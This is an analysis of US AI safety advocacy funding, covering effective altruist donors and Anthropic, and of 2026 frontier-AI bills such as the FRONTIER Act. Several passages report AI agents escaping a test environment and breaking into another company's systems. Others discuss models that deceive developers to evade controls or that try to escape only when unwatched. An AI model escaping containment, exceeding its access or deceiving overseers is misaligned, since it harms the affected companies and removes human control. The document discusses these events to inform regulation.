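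Recipients have different rules about such gifts. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large laboratories. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had no published policy on donations from laboratory employees when Transformer asked. ARI bans money from corporations and, according to its fundraising appeal, from "industry". It is unclear whether the ban would cover a personal gift from an Anthropic engineer.

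### Companies, investors and free-market donors

AI companies and their investors fund advocacy on both sides. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than 13 times the two-year grant to ARI. On the other side, donors to the super PAC Leading the Future include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway.

The industry side is more open than the safety side about who funds its election spending, but its issue advertising is about as opaque as anything in the field. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the safety side for routing election money through a nonprofit that can keep its donors private, whereas the industry side's Leading the Future names all of its donors. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, the nonprofit that buys advertisements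 on AI regulation and "almost certainly has additional, undisclosed donors".

Free-market think tanks such as the Abundance Institute do not have to name their donors either. The institute's AI policy chief used to work in Charles Koch's philanthropic network, but that does not show that Koch money pays for the institute. Critics of effective altruism often rely on equally thin evidence, and both cases call for the same caution.

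Other money comes from foundations with little connection to effective altruism or the AI industry. Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of foundations that includes the Omidyar Network, wants to give ordinary people more say over AI and its developers less, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. ARI therefore gets support from at least one foundation that has its own reasons for wanting regulation, whether or not it shares Coefficient's fear of superintelligence.

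Donors to Coefficient's grantees attract more scrutiny partly because Coefficient publishes its grants. An investor who gives directly to a 501(c)(4) leaves no comparable record. Effective altruist money is thus the subject of many articles partly because it is visible, and the number of articles is weak evidence that hidden donors on other sides have less influence.

### Does effective altruist money serve Anthropic?

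David Sacks, while he was the White House's lead AI official, accused Anthropic of "sophisticated regulatory capture". Others extend the charge to groups that share Anthropic's concerns. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that the company's allies back organisations that warn about AI. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) described critics who believe the safety campaign would push aside American companies that favour more open models.

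The economic argument is that testing, security and reporting rules cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. Anthropic, with more than 5,000 employees, can absorb these costs, but a start-up may not be able to. The rules could also be especially hard on companies that release their models for anyone to download, because they cannot withdraw a model or supervise its users afterwards. If such rules weaken Anthropic's competitors, its shareholders gain, and some of those shareholders also fund groups that want the rules.

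Bills on frontier models usually address the concern about start-ups by exempting smaller developers. This does not fully address the concern about open models, since a large company can release those too. Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. A firm that already spends heavily on safety has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same, so outsiders cannot easily separate its sincerity from its self-interest.

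But the charge is about the groups and their donors as well as the company. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." A denial is easy to make, so a better test is how the groups and donors act when Anthropic and the safety movement want different things.

That happened in October 2026, when a draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator who takes catastrophic risk very seriously, judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the draft was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. A large developer could well want a federal law that removes state rules, so this would have been an odd moment to object if the movement worked for Anthropic.

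The disagreement went beyond one bill. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that prominent safety figures broke openly with Anthropic before its listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded the standards group Guidelight, told Nolan, "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community." He added that many researchers consider it the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, calling for a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves.

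Mowshowitz, Adler and the protesters do not speak for Coefficient's grantees, who might be more polite to protect their budgets. Still, their criticism is the opposite of what the charge predicts for the movement as a whole. Some demands from groups that received early funding from effective altruists would also burden Anthropic. For example, Humans First's demand for government approval before release could delay every product Anthropic sells.

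The charge fits Anthropic's direct spending much better than it fits Coefficient's grants. A company that gives $40 million to an advocacy group is presumably paying for something it wants. Shared acquaintances and an investment in a nonprofit vehicle are not enough to show that the grants serve the same purpose.

### Did a coordinated network manufacture the alarm?

By September 2026, several Trump administration officials had attacked effective altruism by name. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) gives examples. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained that the movement used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, called the ideology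 "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

These officials objected to the movement's philosophy, but they were also in a dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for adversary nations, and Anthropic had sued. The officials were also defending the administration's opposition to most new AI regulation. This helps explain why a movement founded by academics to improve charitable giving became a target, though it doesn't make the officials' criticism wrong.

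The quoted officials mostly attacked the movement's beliefs. Detailed claims of coordination come from partisan investigations. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the America First advocacy group Bull Moose Project, describes a network of donors, "captive think tanks" and front groups that hides a political agenda behind the language of safety. The group says the donors have given more than $611 million to political causes, 99.8% of it to Democrats.

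About $37.8 billion of the $43 billion in the title is money that nobody had yet given. Transformer had reached the same figure in March by estimating the value of the Anthropic co-founders' pledges, which are not binding and have no chosen recipients. The remaining $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient, much of which went to causes such as global health. Moskovitz accounts for $135 million of the political giving, or less than a quarter. Much of the rest must come from others on the Bull Moose Project's list, such as Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, who may have had many reasons to support Democrats.

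The partisan lean is still a problem for groups that call themselves nonpartisan. According to the Bull Moose Project, none of Moskovitz's political money went to Republicans. A Republican staffer who learns this will reasonably ask whether a policy paper from one of Coefficient's grantees has the same lean. The paper may be right, but the group has to work harder to show that it is.

Wang (2026) made a more specific case in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication. Wang's account begins on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of American AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the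 government to slow the development of automated AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode, helped organise the letter.

Wang traced both nonprofits to effective altruism. Guidelight's Page Hedley had held an account on the movement's main online forum since 2015 and had been a director at Longview Philanthropy. Hedley's colleague Adler had given to a political committee that got most of its money from a group Anthropic funds. Encode publicly lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor to AI safety work, among its supporters.

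These facts show that people in the movement know one another, share donors and organised a letter together, but not that anyone manufactured the alarm. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and 1,300 people who build AI for a living chose to sign the letter. The signatories' website named the two nonprofits, so their role was not hidden. The evidence on Adler is especially weak, because a month after Wang's article he told Fortune how little Anthropic represented the safety community.

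Coordination can still matter to a lawmaker, because a congressional office that receives letters from five groups with the same donor may mistake one opinion for five. Groups that share funding should disclose it, and this applies equally to industry groups. A lawmaker can learn very little from the coordination about whether the warning in the letters is true.

Public worry also looks too broad to be the work of a few nonprofits. In a Politico poll that Forlini cited, 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Advocates probably helped spread that idea. But hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign against the movement, and people have many reasons of their own to distrust AI, including jobs, electricity bills and what chatbots say to children.

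Some accusations in Washington about who funds AI advocacy do not involve effective altruism. On 21 July 2026, six House Republicans asked Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche in a letter to have the Justice Department investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence AI policy (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). The letter concerns Chinese and Russian state media, opposition to data centres, and the network of Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China who funds socialist organisations. It relies heavily on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin, and does not mention effective altruism, Coefficient Giving or any AI safety group.

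Their complaint would fit groups such as IAPS badly. The members objected to foreign state media that oppose American export controls, whereas IAPS and the CAIS Action Fund want those controls enforced more strictly. At least one signer, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, was evidently worried about AI itself as well as foreign influence on the debate. Two days later, he and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the OpenAI break-in.

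The House Ways and Means Committee issued subpoenas that summer with the same target. BreakThrough News and the People's Forum, two organisations with ties to Singham, accused the committee of a McCarthy-era "witch hunt" (Dorgan, 2026, *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’*). Neither the letter nor the subpoenas are evidence that Congress is investigating effective altruist donors.

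### Are the donors too close to AI companies to restrain them?

Critics who want stricter rules look at the same friendships, marriages and shareholdings and draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Wang's. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI", and wants "humanists" to lead instead. After Anthropic's listing, Shultz (2026) objected in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the company now employs many newly rich people who belong to the movement or sympathise with it.

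The worry is mostly about what donors decline to fund. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to support her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". PauseAI US wants a treaty that would stop Anthropic's central project. Karnofsky, by contrast, has argued for helping "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". A donor who agrees with Karnofsky may fund safety tests and technical standards for years without funding a campaign to stop a company from building something.

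Elmore's experience may have an innocent explanation. Funders have long feared that clumsy advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue, and they may think that street protests and calls for a global ban don't work. A donor with no Anthropic shares could make the same judgment about tactics. But a donor with ties to the company would also offer this explanation, perhaps sincerely, because people often find reasons to believe what suits their friends.

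Berger's stronger reply is that somebody has to pay for independent scrutiny while governments are slow to provide it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to TNW. Berger said that without philanthropy, that capacity "clearly would not exist". The investigation is good evidence that the grants produce useful expertise. It is weaker evidence of restraint, because OpenAI invited the investigators, and it doesn't show how a grantee would treat Anthropic.

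Coefficient acknowledged part of the problem in October 2025, when it published an appeal for more funders of AI safety. It conceded that it provided too large a share of the field's funding and asked others to "correct our blind spots". People with Anthropic fortunes could add to the number of donors without making the funding much more independent, because many of them would own shares in the company that the field most needs to examine, and they might well ask Coefficient where to give.

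TNW also warned that if AI shares fall sharply, donors who hold them will have less to give, so the budget for scrutinising AI companies would shrink just when the companies are under most pressure to cut corners. This is mainly a future risk, because Coefficient's money still comes largely from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Its dependence on Anthropic will be much easier to judge once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares.

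Wang describes effective altruists who organise to slow AI by law, while Williams describes effective altruists who are too entangled with the industry to stop it. The two accounts cannot both be true of the whole movement, but each may be true of different people in it. The movement includes both Anthropic executives and people who protest outside Anthropic's offices, so a theory that treats it as one actor will be wrong about some of them.

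### Selection and influence

A think tank may agree with its donors for two reasons. Funders may pick groups that already agree with them (selection), or a group may change its views to get or keep a grant (influence). The result looks the same in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't prove either one.

Timing helps distinguish selection from influence. If a funder chose a group for its existing position, the group held that position before the first grant and would keep it after the last. If the funding influenced the group, its position should shift around the time a grant arrives or comes up for renewal. Comparing groups with the same funder also helps, because they should take similar positions if the donor dictates them, at least on the questions the donor cares about.

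Coefficient seems to have funded ARI because it already shared the foundation's concerns, rather than using money to change ARI's views. Gastfriend came from effective altruism and paid for ARI himself before the foundations did, so Coefficient did not have to persuade him that advanced AI might be dangerous. ARI's other donors also make it harder for Coefficient to dictate ARI's positions, though losing a $3 million grant would hurt almost any group of its size.

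IAPS shifted from studying how to set up a regulator to stressing national security. The timing fits the arrival of a Republican administration better than it fits a new grant, since Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had funded IAPS from the start. The donor could still have encouraged the shift, because it had to deal with the same new administration, and public grant records do not show programme officers' private conversations with grantees.

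Humans First no longer receives effective altruist funding, according to its leader, Amy Kremer. It still wants government control of frontier models, which is stricter than what most of Coefficient's current grantees ask for. This suggests that Open Philanthropy's money was not the only reason for the group's position.

IAPS, ARI and Humans First have shared a funder and still take different positions, though all three want the government to do more about advanced AI than the Alliance for the Future does. This is roughly what one would expect if the funder chose groups whose views it found acceptable and then mostly left them alone.

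Transformer provides some evidence of the same kind. It gets most of its funding from Coefficient, yet it published Elmore's accusation, warned of "group think" among effective altruist donors and criticised the safety side's secrecy about election money. A donor that demanded loyalty would presumably have objected. But Transformer is only one publication, and journalists have professional norms about independence that advocacy groups lack.

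None of these cases shows a group reversing its position after a grant, but donors can influence a group without a visible reversal. A group that expects a donor to dislike a proposal can leave it out of the first draft. This may become more common as Anthropic's employees start to donate, because dozens of organisations now know roughly who their future donors will be and where those donors work.

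Funding can also shape a debate without changing anyone's mind, by affecting which groups survive. When the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) ran out of money, groups with milder demands kept their staff. CAIP's own mistakes contributed to its closure, but whatever the cause, the people who had argued for licensing stopped coming to Congress.

Berger wrote in 2024 that without Open Philanthropy's grantees, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help after ChatGPT appeared, and "policymakers would have been slower to act", as quoted in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. A grant-maker has an interest in saying that its grants worked, but the mechanism is plausible and requires no corruption. When a donor pays the salaries of people with one set of concerns, a congressional office looking for an AI expert is more likely to find one of them.

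## What do the groups want the law to require of the most powerful AI models?

Proposals for frontier models range from a worldwide ban on superintelligence to no AI-specific law at all. The groups disagree mostly about whether the developer, an outside auditor or the government should decide that a model is safe enough to release. They also disagree about whether anyone should check that decision before release or only after something goes wrong.

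It is harder to tell what the established institutes want than what the new groups want. Brookings and CNAS take no institutional positions, so their scholars speak for themselves and may contradict one another. Advocacy groups publish their demands, but many will support a weak measure as a step towards a stronger one, so an endorsement doesn't always show what a group ultimately wants.

### A ban or a pause

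PauseAI US supports the strictest proposal, a global treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold that US bills usually set, and it would stop companies from training anything like today's leading models. Governments would enforce the treaty by tracking advanced chips. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, asks for a narrower ban on superintelligence alone, which would last until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that companies can do so safely.

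Supporters of a ban argue that testing comes too late, because a test can find a dangerous ability only after a company has built the system. They also argue that a system capable of deceiving its developers might behave well until the test is over.

Critics usually object that a treaty would need China to take part, and that any country that cheated could gain a lead the others might never close. Supporters reply that inspectors could catch cheating early, because few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. This is plausible for now, but it will be less so if better methods let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips.

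People who want a ban may still support much milder bills. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on MIRI's governance site, called the Senate's AI testing bill "an exciting step" because the bill would create a domestic institution that could support later governance.

### A licence or government approval

Under a licensing system, a developer needs a government agency's approval before releasing a covered model or, in some versions, before training it. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wrote the most complete early proposal, a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2024. It would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems into tiers of concern, with computing power as a main measure, and to issue permits for the most worrying ones. Developers of narrow tools, such as weather forecasters and fraud detectors, could have gotten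 an exemption by filling in a short form. No member of Congress had introduced the bill by the time CAIP closed in 2025.

A similar but milder bill in the previous U.S. Congress, S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office and set cybersecurity standards for frontier developers. Among the new groups, Humans First now makes the most prominent demand for government approval before release.

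A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best and profits from it. It also applies before a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), which it cannot recall afterwards.

But an agency needs a standard to judge against, and no accepted test shows that a frontier model is safe. Officials might also be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but give them little credit for quickly approving a useful model. An administration could use the licence to punish a company it dislikes, and the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic shows that this is a real risk. Deadlines, written reasons and appeals to the courts would limit delay and abuse, but the agency would still lack a standard for judging safety.

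### Mandatory testing and outside audits

Many of the new groups want the law to require developers to let outsiders examine their models, but not necessarily to get a licence before releasing them. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and a coalition of other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders with three minimum demands: binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules. Encode, the CAIS Action Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI signed the letter, as did much older organisations, including Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The letter leaves it to Congress to define which "advanced" systems the rules would cover.

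The signers argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents where they lost control of unreleased models, and that outsiders cannot tell whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports this. Daniel Parshall, director of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, noted in *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) that the public heard from Hugging Face, the victim, five days before it heard from OpenAI, whose agents had broken in.

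One candidate to do the testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a weakness in one such plan. CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release, but it could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. How well the requirement worked would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools.

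The FRONTIER Act (2026), the main House bill on frontier models, would have the Commerce Department license private auditors, called "independent verification organizations," to assess the largest developers. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Representative Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, said a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank founded in 2014, agreed. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the much older Carnegie Endowment, thought outside evaluation would give the government insight into how companies use models internally.

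An auditor that depends on the audited company for its fees has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this in several ways:

- A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry before it gets a licence.
- It can lose the licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored its advice.
- Congress's audit agency must report every year on whether the verifiers are still independent.

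The bill would also shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits. Someone who suffered a serious physical injury in an AI catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would need "clear and convincing evidence" of it. Freedman describes verifiers as "accountable for real-world outcomes", but under this bill almost no one except the official who licenses them could hold them to account.

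The standard they would apply is also looser than it may sound. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass despite a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, because the expected loss is $10 billion. A verifier or a regulation could demand more.

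### Published safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, which the Secure AI Project co-sponsored, and the FRONTIER Act both rely on disclosure. A developer must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, what results would count as too risky, and how it protects its models from theft. The developer must also report serious incidents.

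This approach suits a regulator that knows less than the companies it regulates. Officials can learn good practice from the plans before they write detailed rules. Disclosure is also relatively cheap, which helps explain why groups that dislike heavy regulation can accept it. Hammond praised the FRONTIER Act as "light-touch" because it covers only a handful of companies.

ARI and its allies think this gives companies too much control. A company could publish an undemanding plan, follow it perfectly and stay within the law. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by requiring a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days. The bill lists the subjects these requirements must cover but does not set a level of safety, so the Under Secretary could make them demanding or nearly empty.

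The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report four types of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Only the second requires that anyone has suffered harm. A developer would have 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

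Parshall reads "loss of control" to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. This reading would pressure developers to train models that don't try to escape. Parshall points out that it could also lead to models that try only when nobody is watching. Outsiders would see fewer reports in either case.

Parshall also complains that the bill sets up a reporting system without investigators. The Under Secretary could receive reports but could not subpoena documents to check them. In aviation, by contrast, one confidential system collects reports of near misses, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, has legal powers to investigate crashes. The lack of investigators is less serious for the largest companies, because their licensed verifiers would have access to records and staff, but smaller frontier developers would have no such verifier.

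### Voluntary standards

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute has welcomed the Commerce Department's voluntary testing agreements with developers. Among established institutes, R Street's Adam Thierer made the broader case in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) for relying on technical standards, professional norms and existing law. A voluntary approach needs no threshold because, in principle, any developer could take part.

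Voluntary arrangements can start quickly and change as testing methods improve, whereas Congress might write this year's tests into a law that lasts for decades. Companies may also share more with officials who cannot fine them.

Such commitments extend only as far as companies allow, as the ARI coalition wrote, and they also depend on the administration. Parshall gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022 without a statute. The board produced a respected investigation of a break-in at Microsoft. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board by memo while it was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The National Transportation Safety Board, which has a statute, has lasted about sixty years.

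Supporters of voluntary standards can reply that a statute can also keep a bad rule in force for sixty years. That risk is a good reason to leave technical details to regulations or standards bodies, but a weaker reason to oppose a basic legal duty to submit to testing.

### No AI-specific rules

The lightest option is to apply existing laws. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and people can sue companies for negligence or defective products. President Trump took roughly this position in September 2026, when he said that existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

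Its supporters doubt that regulators can foresee how people will use a new technology. Existing law responds to harms that have occurred, and the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful.

The threat of a lawsuit works less well for catastrophes. A developer that caused a trillion dollars of damage could not pay for it, so the threat deters it less than it should. Victims also have little use for compensation if the harm is bad enough. Sceptics reply that such disasters remain speculative while the costs of regulation are certain. That reply has become harder to defend since AI agents broke into another company's systems without being told to, though the break-in was far from a catastrophe.

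Few of the new groups hold this position without qualification. Even the Alliance for the Future and Build American AI say they want federal rules, although neither has asked for anything as demanding as the ARI coalition's minimum.

### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. A discussion draft invites comments and has no formal status in Congress. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page draft covered the workforce as well as model safety. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explained that the main provisions for frontier developers concerned transparency and audits.

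Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The critics included Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. They had made large changes. Under the draft, a company's duties depended on its revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a frontier model and owe the government nothing. The bill instead starts with computing power and has three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below:

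- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It must publish a report on each new model and report incidents.
- A **large frontier developer** has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety plan, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an independent audit every year.
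- A **very large frontier developer** has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verifier. Parshall estimates that roughly five companies meet this test.

The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. This rule protects small companies if frontier training becomes common, but it would be a problem if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

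The sponsors shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. They also left out the draft's whistleblower protections, which Parshall had considered its best-designed provision. An employee could report an incident through the new confidential channel but would get no new protection against being fired for it.

The bill's strongest power lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the secretary finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without human oversight, or escaping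 control.

According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

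No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds. Parshall worries about how the Commerce Department would work with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency in a crisis, and notes that the bill provides no money for the new office. The Commerce Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary at will, and the position would not require Senate confirmation.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought it was meaningfully better than the June draft, and Knapp, speaking for a group called Secure AI Now, considered it the strongest federal bill on frontier models so far. Trahan's office chose these comments, so they don't show how many groups opposed the bill. Several of the quoted supporters still had reservations.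 The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

The supporters praised the bill for different reasons. Hammond liked it because it leaves most AI companies alone, whereas Bullock praised it as a safety measure. The sponsors encouraged both views. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, stressed in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that it would not burden start-ups.

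The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan listed no further action by early September. That month, Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The bill would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the developer's size. A developer that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's summary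 of the bill (2025).

The bill is probably milder than the approval system that journalists described. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, and the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote of "testing and approval". The bill bars developers from releasing a model unless they have taken part in the programme and given the department the information it wants. Hawley's office (2025) likewise described a duty to submit information before deployment. A company could apparently comply in full, do badly in the tests and still release its model. Officials would at least know the results beforehand and could use them to argue for stronger powers.

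Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 to ask for a vote on their bill, which had been with the Senate Commerce Committee for a year. They argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. By then, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, was negotiating a different bill.

### The Senate negotiations

Cruz was working with the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Rozen, they discussed a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking these steps and could send government auditors to test its products. They also discussed a role for the federal courts when the government wanted to block a model.

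A duty of care is flexible, because courts can expect more of developers as safety methods improve. It is also vague, and Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" care. A developer might not learn that it had done too little until a judge ruled against it.

The talks gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold described disagreements over how far the bill should go. On 14 September, Trump's comments suggested that he would not sign new rules. The ARI coalition's letter followed two days later, while the bill's terms were still undecided. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether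 the senators could introduce anything before the election. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that lawmakers from both parties formed a caucus in November to write AI safety legislation.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a government licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

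The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model and defend the decision afterward, while Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade a judge before the model had to stop. Anthropic's approach could delay action in a real emergency, but it would protect a company from a mistaken or hostile official. Anthropic had already sued the administration over its designation as a supply-chain risk, so it had an obvious reason to want a judge involved from the start. Unlicensed evaluators are harder to defend, because a developer could look for a lenient one.

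Anthropic's draft, the Senate outline, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would all override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that its wording on this point was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

None of the five proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Main duties | How the government could stop a model | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
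| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Frontier developers with enough revenue | Transparency, audits, incident reports within 15 days | No equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders | Not introduced; its frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Model and incident reports; for larger developers, safety plans, audits and licensed verifiers | Temporary order from the Commerce Secretary | Referred to two House committees, July 2026 |
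| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations | Information for the Energy Department and participation in its tests | Ban on release by developers that do not take part | In the Senate Commerce Committee; sponsors asked for a vote, September 2026 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Not settled | Reasonable care, with proof on request; government tests | Probably through the federal courts | Stalled, September 2026 |
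| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Evaluation, by evaluators without a licence | Court order, on proof of imminent catastrophic risk | Under revision, October 2026 |

### One developer under each proposal

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to sell access to it. Over the past three years, the company has had $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI development. Suppose also that each proposal has become law and all its deadlines have passed.

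Under the **FRONTIER Act**, Alder counts as a very large frontier developer. It must have registered with the Commerce Department and published a safety plan. It tests the new model against the risk limits in that plan, brings in a third party to check the results, and decides whether to release. Its licensed verifier can see unredacted records throughout and reports to the Commerce Department at least every six months. If the verifier recommends changes, Alder has 14 days to say what it will do. By the day of release, Alder publishes a report on the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments.

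Alder can release a model without anyone's permission, including the verifier's, but it must follow its own plan. If the plan rules out releasing a model that can help to make biological weapons, and Alder releases one anyway, the Attorney General can seek a court order and a fine of up to $1 million a day. That fine alone might not deter Alder, which spends about $11 million a day on AI. The penalty of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would be a much stronger deterrent.

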